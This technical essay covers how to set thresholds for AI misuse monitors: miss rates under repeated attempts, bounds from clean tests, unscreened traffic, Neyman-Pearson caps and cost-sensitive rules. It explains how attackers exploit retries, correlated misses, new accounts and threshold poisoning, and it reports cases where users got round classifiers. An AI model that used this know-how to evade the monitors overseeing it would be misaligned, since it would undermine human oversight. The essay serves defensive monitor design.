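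The error budget depends on how much harm a single answer can do. Anthropic and thezvi agree that sustained use of a model probably raises the risk more than a single exchange does. Anthropic thinks one exchange is unlikely to help anyone much, whereas thezvi thinks it could help substantially, because someone with only one obstacle left may need only one answer. If Anthropic is right, an isolated miss among many alarms does little harm, so the operator should count missed users or projects, but if a single answer can be enough, every missed exchange matters.

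The third premise is the weakest as stated. In one of its safeguards plans, Anthropic lists real-time classifiers as one of six layers, alongside offline monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty, threat intelligence and rapid response to new attacks. Users can also turn to other companies' models. The threat report describes a platform for life scientists whose operator sent biology requests to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them, so a perfect monitor on Claude would not have stopped those scientists from getting answers.

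Still, the same report includes a case where the monitor made a difference. A researcher outside the United States spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. All of them went to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers block such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic judges that the models gave mainly clerical help. The layers also depend on one another. Anthropic discovered the life scientists' platform because a classifier had blocked a request to help write a grant application for work on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. If the classifier had missed that request, the investigators would have had no alarm to follow up.

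### Repeated attempts

A fixed test set usually counts each harmful prompt once, but a person whom the monitor blocks can try again. If the monitor misses a share *m* of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one miss in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *m*)^*k*.

If a monitor misses 5% of attempts, someone who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one past it, which is enough if they need only one answer. To keep that chance down to 5%, the operator would need a miss rate of about 0.26% per attempt.

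The 64% figure assumes that blocked attempts have no consequences. If the first alarm leads a reviewer to close the account, the user has to succeed on the first try, and the chance of success falls to 5%. Repeated requests then help the defender, because each one is another chance to catch the user. A user who needs five answers has about a 1 in 3 million chance of getting them all without an alarm.

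Real reviewers will not act on every alarm, since most alarms concern harmless users when harmful traffic is rare. If a reviewer closes the account after a share *r* of true alarms, a user who keeps trying gets a request through before losing the account with probability

*m* / (*m* + (1 − *m*) × *r*).

If *m* is 5%, this gives 5% when every alarm closes the account, about 10% when half do, and 34% when one in ten does. An operator can therefore gain as much from better review as from a better monitor.

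Both results also assume that misses are independent, which they rarely are. A monitor that misses or catches a request tends to do the same with close variants of it. The table compares three monitors, each with an average miss rate of about 5%, facing users who each make 20 attempts.

| How attempts are related | At least one miss | No alarm at all |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64% | practically 0% |
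| The monitor always misses 4% of users and misses 1% of the others' attempts | 21% | 4% |
| All of a user's attempts have the same outcome | 5% | 5% |

When misses are correlated, attackers gain less from retrying, but account review also becomes less useful. In the last two rows, one harmful user in 20 or 25 never sets off an alarm, however long the account stays open. All three monitors can have the same 5% miss rate on a test set, so the operator also needs to know whether the misses are scattered or concentrated in a few kinds of request.

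Attackers can also learn from each refusal. If they do, later attempts are more likely to succeed than the first, and the 64% is too low. Closing an account stops only someone who cannot easily open another. If new accounts are free, the retry formula applies again with accounts in place of attempts. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the life scientists' platform in May 2026, the operator regained access within days.

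### How little a clean test proves

Suppose that a monitor catches every harmful example in a test. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance of that happening with *n* independent examples is (1 − *m*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *m* gives the highest miss rate that the result leaves plausible, the upper 95% bound:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 100 examples and no misses, the true miss rate could still be about 3%, and with 3,000 it could be 0.1%. Showing that the miss rate is no higher than the 0.26% needed against 20 independent attempts would take nearly 1,200 harmful examples with no misses.

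A few misses raise the bound. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards caught 407 of 410 attempts in a test of browser exploitation. The measured miss rate is 0.7%, but the upper bound is about 1.9%, even if the attempts were independent and resembled real attacks. If many attempts were repeats of the same few tasks, the effective sample was smaller and the bound is higher.

Examples are scarcest for the subjects where misses matter most. In a test set of 600 harmful prompts, six might concern the most dangerous subject. If a probe detects all 600, the upper bound on its overall miss rate is about 0.5%, but the upper bound for those six prompts alone is 39%. Adding thousands of examples of routine misuse would tighten the first bound but not change the second.

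Misses are also hard to measure in live traffic, because they are rare. In the first section's example, a monitor screened a million exchanges and missed 10 of the 100 harmful ones. A reviewer who read 10,000 of the unflagged exchanges at random would have a 90% chance of finding none of those 10. By the same bound, if the reviewer found nothing, there could still be up to 300 missed exchanges in the million. Since the monitor caught 90, the audit could not rule out a miss rate of 77% (300 of 390).

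Operators can find more misses per hour of reading by having a second monitor pick out suspicious exchanges for people to read, but this leaves out whatever both monitors miss.

### Traffic that no monitor reads

Harmful exchanges that bypass the monitor have a miss rate of 100%. If a share *u* of harmful traffic goes unscreened, the overall miss rate is

*u* + (1 − *u*) × *m*.

When *m* is 5% and *u* is 10%, the total is 14.5%. Improving the monitor so that *m* falls to 1% lowers the total to 10.9%, and no threshold can bring it below 10%.

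Anthropic had such a gap for eleven months, from May 2025 until April 2026. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's biology classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these people, and many vendors had no screening that would have stopped even a low-skilled attacker. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so Anthropic could find harmful exchanges only by going back to the raw transcripts.

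Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors and other users typed during the period, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from deliberate testing of the safeguards. So a miss rate of 100% over 133 million exchanges seems to have caused little or no harm, probably because very few contractors wanted to cause any. But this conclusion depends on how reliably Sonnet 5 recognised dangerous transcripts. If it recognised only half of them, it missed about as many as it found.

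The episode changed Anthropic's view of its past risk more than its view of any classifier. In August the company corrected its February rating of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low", and it now rates the current risk as low but not negligible. thezvi reports that Anthropic's main worry is that other mistakes of this kind may exist, and shares that worry. In the one other known case, a few contractors obtained a key that gave them unrestricted conversations with Mythos Preview. Anthropic reviewed the logs and considers the risk from that incident low.

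Few people on a contractor platform may have bad intentions, but a known gap in screening attracts such people. Harmful traffic can then be much more likely to go unscreened than traffic overall. Anthropic concedes that a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of its vendors before April 2026.

### Misuse that the rules allow

A miss rate also depends on what the operator counts as harmful. The September threat report includes three biology cases in which the classifiers did not stop the work, even though they had not malfunctioned. In the first, someone used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour, on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The classifiers allowed it because the proposal was to weaken a virus by deleting a gene, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen that gene's function.

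The other two cases involved venoms and toxins. One researcher built a system for designing venom-based molecules. The stated goal was painkillers, but the system's collection also included molecules that paralyse. Another researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic says the classifiers let this work proceed by design, because they are meant to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential. Letting these exchanges through was correct by that standard, but someone who judges by what the work might lead to could count some of them as misses.

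The report gives no miss rate, and readers could not calculate one from its cases. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, withheld the names of the institutions and does not claim the scientists intended harm. When it searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, mostly ordinary civilian science. Calculating a miss rate from these would require deciding which of the 35 were harmful, and Anthropic says it cannot reliably tell a user's intent in such technical work.

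An operator can therefore lower its measured miss rate by narrowing the definition of harm, without improving the monitor. A narrower definition may still be right, as it was for the elementary biology questions that Fable 5 blocked at launch. But miss rates from before and after the change are comparable only if the operator scores both versions of the monitor against the same definition.

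## Capping one error: the Neyman-Pearson approach

An operator who cannot say what a missed detection costs may still know how many false alarms users will put up with. That is enough for the Neyman-Pearson approach, in which the operator caps one error rate and then looks for the rule that makes the other as low as the cap allows. With a cap *a* on false alarms, the problem is to

minimise the miss rate, subject to FPR ≤ *a*.

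Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved this problem in 1933 for tests of scientific hypotheses. Statisticians call the capped error "type I" and the other "type II". In work on classifiers, type I means whichever error the user most wants to limit, so "type I errors" in a paper may mean misses. The mathematics is the same either way, but is easiest to follow with false alarms as the capped error.

### The best rule under a cap

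According to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best rule depends only on the likelihood ratio. For each kind of exchange, this ratio is the fraction of harmful traffic that is of that kind, divided by the fraction of harmless traffic that is of that kind. As an example with invented figures, suppose a monitor can tell four kinds of exchange apart.

| Kind | Share of harmless exchanges | Share of harmful exchanges | Likelihood ratio |
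|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | 40% | 200 |
| B | 0.8% | 32% | 40 |
| C | 4% | 20% | 5 |
| D | 95% | 8% | 0.08 |

Flagging a kind of exchange uses some of the false-alarm budget and adds some detections. The likelihood ratio is the number of detections per unit of budget, so the operator should flag the kinds with the highest ratios first. With false alarms capped at 1%, the operator can flag both A and B, which together make up 72% of harmful exchanges. Any budget moved from B to C would yield only an eighth as many detections for the same number of false alarms.

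The general proof follows the same reasoning. Let *f*₁(*x*) be the share of harmful exchanges that are of kind *x*, and *f*₀(*x*) the share of harmless ones. The likelihood-ratio rule flags *x* when *f*₁(*x*) > *C* × *f*₀(*x*), with the cutoff *C* chosen so that its FPR is exactly *a*. Write *r**(*x*) = 1 if this rule flags *x* and 0 if it does not, and let *r*(*x*) be the same for any other rule that respects the cap. Then for every *x*,

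(*r**(*x*) − *r*(*x*)) × (*f*₁(*x*) − *C* × *f*₀(*x*)) ≥ 0.

If the second bracket is positive, the likelihood-ratio rule flags *x*, so *r** is 1 and *r* cannot be larger. If it is negative, *r** is 0 and *r* cannot be smaller. The product is therefore never negative. Adding it up over all kinds of exchange gives

*D** − *D* ≥ *C* × (*F** − *F*),

where *D* stands for a rule's detection rate and *F* for its FPR. Since *F** equals the cap and *F* is at most the cap, the right side cannot be negative, and no other rule detects more. The cutoff *C* is also the slope of the ROC curve at that point, which makes it the price the cap implies.

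This argument does not depend on prevalence. By contrast, a rule that minimises total errors flags an exchange only when the likelihood ratio exceeds the number of harmless exchanges per harmful one. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, that cutoff is 9,999. Every likelihood ratio in the table is far below this, so the rule would flag nothing and still be right 99.99% of the time.

Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion*, faced this problem with posts about strikes on the Chinese platform Sina Weibo. Censors had deleted many posts about real strikes, so these posts were rarer in the data than they had been on the platform. Five standard classifiers, trained to minimise total errors, missed between 67% and 100% of them. With the share missed capped at 20%, the same methods missed between 15% and 20%. The best rule under such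 a cap stays the same when the class proportions change, as long as the posts within each class look the same as before.

A probe can use any score that rises with the likelihood ratio, because such a score ranks exchanges in the same order and so gives the same set of threshold rules. The true probability of harm is one such score, and cross-entropy training pushes the probe's output toward it. But a real probe only approximates that probability, and the lemma gives no bound on how much detection the approximation loses.

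### When the cap falls inside a tie

With a cap of 2% instead of 1%, flagging A and B leaves half the budget unspent, but flagging all of C as well would bring the FPR to 5%. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, give the two conditions that the best cutoff *C* has to satisfy:

FPR when flagging ratios above *C* ≤ *a* ≤ FPR when flagging ratios of *C* or more.

Here *C* is 5, and the two FPRs are 1% and 5%. When the first FPR is below the cap, as it is here, the best rule flags exchanges exactly at the cutoff with a probability that brings the FPR up to the cap. That leaves room for 1 more percentage point, and flagging all of kind C would add 4, so the rule flags a quarter of kind C at random. Detection rises from 72% to 77%.

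Few operators would want this, because a user who sends the same harmless question twice may have it blocked once and answered once, and an attacker whose request is of kind C can send it again. Leaving budget unused lowers detection by five points but keeps the rule predictable.

Probe scores are decimal numbers and seldom tie, but ties do occur when a language model grades an exchange with a whole number. Alfano and colleagues note that, with such monitors, ties can push the FPR above its target when the threshold is lowered to the next score. Gao avoids this by raising an alarm only when a score is strictly above the threshold. Ties can then make the monitor raise fewer alarms than the cap allows, but they cannot break the cap.

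### Why matching the cap in a sample isn't enough

Nobody knows how harmless scores will be distributed in future traffic, so developers have to estimate the threshold from a sample of harmless exchanges. If they set it so that the sample FPR equals the cap, the FPR in the wider population exceeds the cap about half the time.

Suppose an operator with a 1% cap scores 1,000 harmless exchanges and sets the threshold so that exactly 10 exceed it. If the sample happens to contain unusually few high-scoring exchanges, the threshold will be too low and the true FPR will exceed 1%; if it contains unusually many, the threshold will be too high. The chance that the true FPR exceeds 1% is about 58%, and there is a 5% chance that it exceeds 1.7%. A larger sample makes the overshoot smaller, but the chance of exceeding the cap stays near 50%.

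Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, showed this in a simulation. Scores in each class followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for the capped class and 2 for the other. They generated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 examples each, and in each one chose the lowest threshold whose sample error was at most 5%. Only about half of these thresholds kept the true error under 5%. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the error over five parts of the data, did no better.

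In *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that advanced neural networks predicting which chemical compounds are harmful could exceed the intended error rate in 70% to 90% of repeated experiments. They attribute this to scores that are unstable when examples are few and the classes are unbalanced.

### The umbrella algorithm

To keep the FPR reliably under the cap, the operator has to aim below it. Tong, Feng and Li developed an algorithm that calculates how far below. They call it an umbrella algorithm because it works with any classifier that produces a score. The operator chooses the cap *a* and a tolerance *d*, the acceptable chance that the true FPR exceeds the cap, and then follows these steps:

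1. Split the harmless examples at random into two halves. Train the probe on one half together with the harmful examples, and hold out the other half, *n* examples.
2. Score the held-out examples and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For each rank *k* from 1 to *n*, compute *v*(*k*) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) (1 − *a*)^*j* *a*^(*n*−*j*), where the sum runs over *j* from *k* to *n* and C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* items from *n*.
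4. Find the smallest *k* for which *v*(*k*) is at most *d*. Use the *k*-th lowest score as the threshold, and flag only scores above it.

The sum in step 3 is the chance of breaking the cap. The ideal threshold is the one that exactly a share *a* of all harmless exchanges would exceed. The chosen threshold breaks the cap only if it is below the ideal one. Because the chosen threshold is the *k*-th lowest held-out score, at least *k* held-out scores must then be below the ideal threshold. Each held-out score is below it with probability 1 − *a*, independently of the others, so the chance that *k* or more are below it is the upper tail of a binomial distribution, which is *v*(*k*). This calculation does not depend on how the scores are distributed or how good the probe is.

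The algorithm also has a minimum sample size. The most cautious choice is *k* = *n*, which puts the threshold at the highest held-out score. Then only one term of the sum remains, (1 − *a*)^*n*, and if even that exceeds *d*, no rank will do. Solving (1 − *a*)^*n* ≤ *d* for *n* gives

*n* ≥ ln(*d*) / ln(1 − *a*),

rounded up. With *d* at 5%, a cap of 5% needs 59 held-out examples, a cap of 0.1% needs 2,995 and a cap of 0.05% needs 5,990. These are roughly 3/*a*, like the bound on the miss rate after a clean test, because both come from the chance of seeing no errors in *n* tries.

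An operator with only the minimum number of examples must set the threshold at the highest score in the sample to keep the guarantee, so the probe misses more harmful content. The table compares the two methods for a 1% cap and a 5% tolerance.

| Held-out harmless examples | Alarms allowed when the sample FPR may equal the cap | Alarms the umbrella algorithm allows | Resulting sample FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
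| 299 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 4 | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 83 | 0.83% |

In the simulation, the umbrella algorithm kept the true error on the capped class under 5% in at least 95% of the data sets. It held out about 250 examples of that class, which makes the typical true error about 2.8%. At that error rate, the classifier detects about 54% of the other class, while a threshold with a true error of exactly 5% would detect 64%. Tong, Feng and Li also repeated the random split several times and combined the resulting classifiers by vote. In their experiments, this reduced the uncapped error and kept the other error under its cap, but their proof covers only a single split.

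Gao applied the same kind of rule to activation monitors, with a 5% tolerance. A probe that detects high-stakes inputs had only 69 harmless examples available, so a 5% cap put the threshold at the highest of their scores. The probe then flagged 1% of harmless test inputs and caught half of the high-stakes ones, leaving most of the error budget unused for lack of data. A monitor of web-browsing agents had only 23 independent harmless examples, and even a 10% cap needs 29. Gao's procedure therefore set no threshold, and the resulting zero false alarms could easily have been misreported as a success.

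The guarantee also requires the held-out examples to be independent of one another and to come from the same distribution as future traffic. Ten thousand messages from 50 users provide much less information than 10,000 independent examples. For a probe that monitors agents for planted instructions, Gao used 100 harmless cases to get an upper bound of 8.9% on the FPR. The FPR on test cases was 18.7%. An FPR that high would have had a probability of about 0.2% if the two sets had come from the same distribution, so they almost certainly did not.

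### The case for capping misses

Statisticians who work on this problem usually cap the more severe error. In Tong, Feng and Li's cancer example, that error is telling a patient with cancer that they are healthy. Liu and colleagues cap the error of classifying a harmful compound as safe. *HNPclassifier* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents software for classes ordered by severity, such as stages of a disease, that caps only the mistakes that put a severe case in a milder class. For a monitor, this convention suggests capping misses. If a miss can do thousands of times as much harm as a false alarm, it seems perverse to guarantee a limit on false alarms and accept whatever miss rate results.

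Tong, Xia and colleagues add a moral argument for a cap. It lets operators act when they cannot agree on how serious each error is, or when weighing a death against an expense seems unacceptable, as it does to many people in fields such as medicine. This is useful in practice, since a committee that would never agree on how much money a life is worth may agree on a 5% limit. The moral argument is weaker, because choosing the limit still means weighing one error against the other. The only reason to prefer 5% to 1% is that the stricter cap would burden too many healthy patients.

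The algorithm needs little change. The operator holds out harmful examples instead of harmless ones and sets the threshold near the bottom of their scores. In Yang and colleagues' version, *k* is the largest rank for which Σ C(*n*, *j*) *a*^*j* (1 − *a*)^(*n*−*j*), summed over *j* from 0 to *k* − 1, is at most *d*, and the monitor flags everything that scores at or above the *k*-th lowest harmful score. The minimum sample size is the same. With 59 harmful examples and a 5% cap, the threshold is the lowest of their scores.

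*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) caps misses for a different kind of monitor, a language model that reads an input and answers "block" or "allow". The model gives no score, so there is no threshold to adjust. The method repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and accepts only versions whose missed-attack rate is, with 90% confidence, below the cap. Among those, it picks the one that blocks the fewest harmless inputs. The table gives the results on BIPIA, a public set of texts with hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI system.

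| Judge | Cap on missed attacks | Attacks missed in the test | Harmless inputs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 2% | 42% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20% | 11% | 14% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30% | 20% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10% | 1% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20% | 14% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 18% | 11% |

The caps held every time, but few products would be usable if they blocked 42% of harmless inputs. On an easier set of attacks, GPT-5.4 mini blocked only 6% under the same 10% cap, so the share of harmless inputs blocked depends heavily on how well the monitor separates them from attacks. Some of the blocking also comes from the margin needed to be confident that the cap holds, since both judges missed far fewer attacks than the 10% allowed.

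The strongest reason against capping misses is that harmful examples are scarce. A 0.1% cap needs 2,995 held-out examples of the harm, and nobody has that many for the most dangerous subjects. Tong, Feng and Li had the same problem with data on state-led mass killings, where only 60 of 6,365 observations preceded a mass killing. Holding out half of those 60 gives enough examples to support a cap of about 7% at best, with 90% confidence. They suggested a cap of 20% for analysts who want to raise false alarms in no more than 40% of the other cases.

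Tong, Xia and colleagues offer a way around the minimum. If the scores follow a bell curve, an operator can estimate its centre and width from a few dozen examples and calculate the threshold. The threshold is accurate only if the scores fit the assumed curve, and tight caps depend on the curve's far end, where there are no examples to check the fit. For a 0.1% cap, the threshold lies 3.09 standard deviations from the centre. If the true curve has somewhat heavier tails (such as Student's *t* with five degrees of freedom), about 0.5% of cases lie beyond that point, five times the cap.

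A cap on misses holds only for attacks drawn from the same population as the examples used to set it, but attackers change what they send to evade detection. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) places a classifier's boundary so that it catches every harmful example in the observed data. It describes the result as a zero-miss guarantee on that data, which does not extend to new attacks.

Jawad and colleagues concede that their certificate can become invalid if the mix of attacks changes, and that it does not cover attackers who adapt. They did test a simple form of persistence by letting an attacker try up to 100 variants of each attack on GPT-4o mini. The instructions certified at a 10% cap missed no more than 7% of attacks, while those from an ordinary prompt optimiser missed 80% by the 40th variant. This is encouraging, but the certified instructions also blocked 42% of harmless inputs.

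### The case for capping false alarms

Developers of deployed monitors mostly cap false alarms. For the first version of Anthropic's system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), the developers tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits. The system could add at most 0.5 percentage points to refusals on longer WildChat conversations, wrongly flag at most 5% of single WildChat questions, and add at most 5 points on OR-Bench, the set of harmless prompts that sound suspicious. This is the Neyman-Pearson problem with three caps instead of one, although the thresholds met the limits on samples, without the margin that the umbrella algorithm adds. The next version of the system also capped false alarms, with a limit of 0.1% on WildChat.

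The best argument for this practice is that the operator can sample the traffic the guarantee covers. A popular service handles 5,990 harmless exchanges in minutes, so even a cap of 0.05% is practical. The people who send them are not trying to get past the monitor, so next week's harmless traffic will mostly resemble this week's. If something does change, the operator can measure the FPR again. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that updates to a language model shift the FPR of a probe trained on the old version, and that resetting the threshold with harmless reference prompts returns the FPR to its target. Correcting the miss rate is harder because it requires a fresh supply of realistic attacks.

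A cap on false alarms also fits how an operator runs the service, because it limits how many users the monitor interrupts and how many alarms reviewers have to read. The operator may soon switch off a monitor that exceeds either limit.

But harmless traffic is less uniform than this argument assumes. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), thresholds that flagged 1% of WildChat flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of LMSYS, another public collection of chatbot conversations. Lowering the LMSYS rate to 1% required stricter thresholds, which flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat. A threshold that meets a 1% cap on one population can therefore exceed it on another. The umbrella algorithm doesn't prevent this, because its guarantee covers only the population that supplied the examples.

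If an operator resets the threshold from live traffic, assuming that nearly all of it is harmless, attackers can push the threshold up by sending many high-scoring requests. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* warns of this poisoning, and its successful resets used trusted prompts instead.

The most important objection is that a cap on false alarms doesn't limit how much harmful content the monitor misses. A monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies every such cap. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* shows that a working probe can come close to this. In one of its tests, a linear probe missed 338 of 344 requests at an FPR of 0.1%, 270 at 1% and 107 at 10%. The 344 are a selected group, so the miss rate on harmful traffic in general may be lower, but an operator who looked only at the FPR would have seen that the probe met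 the 1% cap and not that it missed 78% of these requests.

### Choosing the cap by what an alarm does

When an operator caps one type of error, the weaker the monitor is, the more errors of the other type it can make. If the operator caps misses, a weak monitor flags many harmless requests, much as happened with biology questions at the launch of Fable 5. Capping false alarms instead means that more harmful requests get through without anyone noticing. This is more dangerous, but an operator can't prevent it by setting a cap on misses that no data can support.

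What an alarm does is a better guide to which error to cap. When an alarm only sends the exchange to another check, a false alarm does little harm, and capping misses is reasonable even if the figure is rough. Cunningham and colleagues followed this logic in a two-stage system. They set the threshold of the low-compute first stage so that it flagged the vast majority of examples from the company's own attack exercises, and accepted that about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. The second stage can refuse, so they capped the share of WildChat it could flag. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a similar first stage, which has to catch at least 95% of biology-related content before a reasoning model checks whether it is dangerous.

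When an alarm blocks the user, the evidence favours a cap on false alarms, because that is the only guarantee the data can support. The operator should also set a minimum detection rate and not rely on a monitor that falls below it. Gao required each monitor to catch at least 80% of the target cases under both a 5% and a 10% cap, and none did. On high-stakes inputs, the best combination of probe and text features caught 64% under the 5% cap and 74% under the 10% cap. Meeting the minimum on known attacks gives no assurance about new ones, but a monitor that fails even on known attacks should not be the main barrier.

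A monitor can cap both errors if it is allowed to leave some items undecided. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) addresses cases where even the lowest miss rate attainable under a cap on false alarms is unacceptable. Its classifier flags items that score above an upper threshold, clears those that score below a lower one and leaves the rest undecided. The method uses a labelled sample to set both thresholds so that each error stays under its own cap among the items that receive a decision.

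Nothing then limits the number of undecided items. With the two bell curves of the earlier simulation, a single threshold at a 5% FPR misses 36% of harmful items. Holding both errors to 5% of the decided items leaves about 43% of each class undecided. A monitor that screens a million exchanges a day, nearly all of them harmless, would send more than 400,000 to a second check. Another classifier could handle that volume, but a person could not. The caps also don't cover the undecided exchanges, which are the hardest to judge, so the second check needs its own error budget.

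## Pricing both errors with cost-sensitive classification

In cost-sensitive classification, the operator assigns each type of error a weight based on how bad it is, and the two weights determine the threshold. This requires the operator to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, which capping false alarms does not.

### The threshold that minimises expected cost

Let *p* be the probability that an exchange is harmful, given everything the monitor can detect about it. Write c_FP for the cost of a false alarm and c_FN for the cost of a miss. Flagging the exchange is a mistake only if it is harmless, so flagging costs (1 − *p*) × c_FP on average, while letting it through costs *p* × c_FN. Flagging is therefore cheaper when *p* × c_FN > (1 − *p*) × c_FP, and solving for *p* gives the rule:

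flag when *p* > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the operator should flag an exchange when the probability that it is harmful is above 50%. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about 0.1%, and the operator should flag many exchanges that are almost certainly harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) makes the same point about a bank, which can be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

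Only the ratio of the two costs matters, but the operator has to measure both from the same baseline. Elkan shows how easy this is to get wrong, using a cost table supplied with a well-known set of German loan data. The table assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to either correct decision. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same cash whoever the applicant was, so both kinds of refusal should cost the same. Suppose the bank has one customer for each of the table's four outcomes. It loses 5 on the borrower who defaults and earns 1 on the one who repays, for a net loss of 4. If it instead lends to four customers who all repay, it gains 4. The two results differ by 8, but the table gives a difference of only 6.

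An operator makes a similar mistake by setting the cost of a miss to the total damage from the misuse, rather than only the damage that a flag would have prevented.

How bad each error is can also vary from one exchange to the next. In Elkan's credit card example, refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20 and refusing a legitimate one loses it $20. Approving a payment of *x* dollars loses *x* if it is fraudulent and earns 2% of *x* if it is not. The bank should refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $10,000 payment when it exceeds about 2%. By the same reasoning, a monitor could have a lower threshold for virology than for phishing.

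To compare this rule with a cap, it helps to write it in terms of the likelihood ratio, here called *L*. By Bayes' rule, the odds *p* / (1 − *p*) equal *L* × π / (1 − π), where π is the prevalence. The rule becomes

flag when *L* > (c_FP / c_FN) × (1 − π) / π.

This rule has the same form as the Neyman-Pearson rule, but its cutoff comes from the weights on the two errors and the prevalence of harm instead of a cap on one error rate. The four invented kinds of exchange from the previous section, A to D, had likelihood ratios of 200, 40, 5 and 0.08. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful and a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the cutoff is about 10, so the operator should flag A and B. An exchange of kind B has a 0.4% chance of being harmful, which is above the 0.1% threshold.

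### Every cap implies a price

A cap of 1% also led to flagging A and B, and this agreement is no accident. Let *M* be the miss rate and *F* the FPR. The standard way to minimise *M* while keeping *F* at or below a cap *a* is to add the cap to the objective with a multiplier λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and minimise *M* + λ(*F* − *a*). The expected cost per exchange is

π × c_FN × *M* + (1 − π) × c_FP × *F*.

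Dividing this by π × c_FN does not change which rule is best, and leaves *M* plus a multiple of *F*. The two problems therefore have the same solution when that multiple equals λ, which means that

c_FN / c_FP = (1 − π) / (π × λ).

*Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (Tian and Feng, 2021) extends this link to any number of classes. It solves problems with capped error rates by searching for the costs that produce the required rates. The multiplier is the cutoff *C* of the Neyman-Pearson rule, so it is also the slope of the ROC curve. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* (Provost and Fawcett) uses that slope to find the best point on the curve for any pair of costs and any prevalence.

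In the four-kinds example, any cutoff between 5 and 40 flags exactly A and B. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a 1% cap is therefore consistent with treating a miss as anywhere from 250 to 2,000 times as bad as a false alarm. This implied ratio depends on the false alarms per detection for the last detections gained, not on the average. Flagging A and B together produces 139 false alarms per detection, but B alone produces 250, so an operator who considers a miss only 200 times as bad as a false alarm should flag only A.

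The correspondence is exact only when the operator knows how scores are distributed. In *Bridging Cost-sensitive and Neyman-Pearson Paradigms for Asymmetric Binary Classification*, Li, Tong and Li (2020) tested the common shortcut of trying a range of costs and keeping the smallest one that brings the error on held-out data under the cap. They set a cap of 10% and ran four classification methods on three kinds of simulated data, repeating each combination 200 times. In nine of the twelve combinations, the true error exceeded the cap in 19.5% to 82.5% of runs. An operator who wants a guaranteed cap still needs a margin like that of the umbrella algorithm.

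### When traffic or the monitor changes

Caps and prices lead to different decisions when prevalence changes. The table shows this for the four kinds of exchange, pricing a miss at 1,000 false alarms. Costs are per million exchanges, in units of one false alarm.

| Prevalence | Cutoff from prices | Kinds flagged | FPR | Cost with prices | Cost with a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | A | 0.2% | 8,000 | 12,800 |
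| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | A, B | 1% | 38,000 | 38,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | A, B, C | 5% | 130,000 | 290,000 |

The capped rule always flags A and B, so if attacks become ten times as common, it still misses 28% of them. The cost-sensitive rule lowers the miss rate to 8% by interrupting five times as many harmless users.

The priced threshold on the probability of harm stays at 0.1% as prevalence changes, but each score corresponds to a different probability. Elkan proves a formula for converting a probability that is correct at one prevalence into one that is correct at another, assuming that harmful and harmless exchanges each look the same at both. If a probe is trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless exchanges, and its scores are accurate probabilities for that mixture, the right thresholds on the raw score would be 0.99, 0.91 and 0.50 for the three rows of the table.

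However, the operator has to know the prevalence to move the threshold, and prevalence is as hard to measure as the miss rate. An operator who believes prevalence is 1 in 1,000 when it is 1 in 10,000 will flag A, B and C, which raises the total cost from 38,000 to 58,000. Without a reliable estimate, it may be better to leave the threshold alone.

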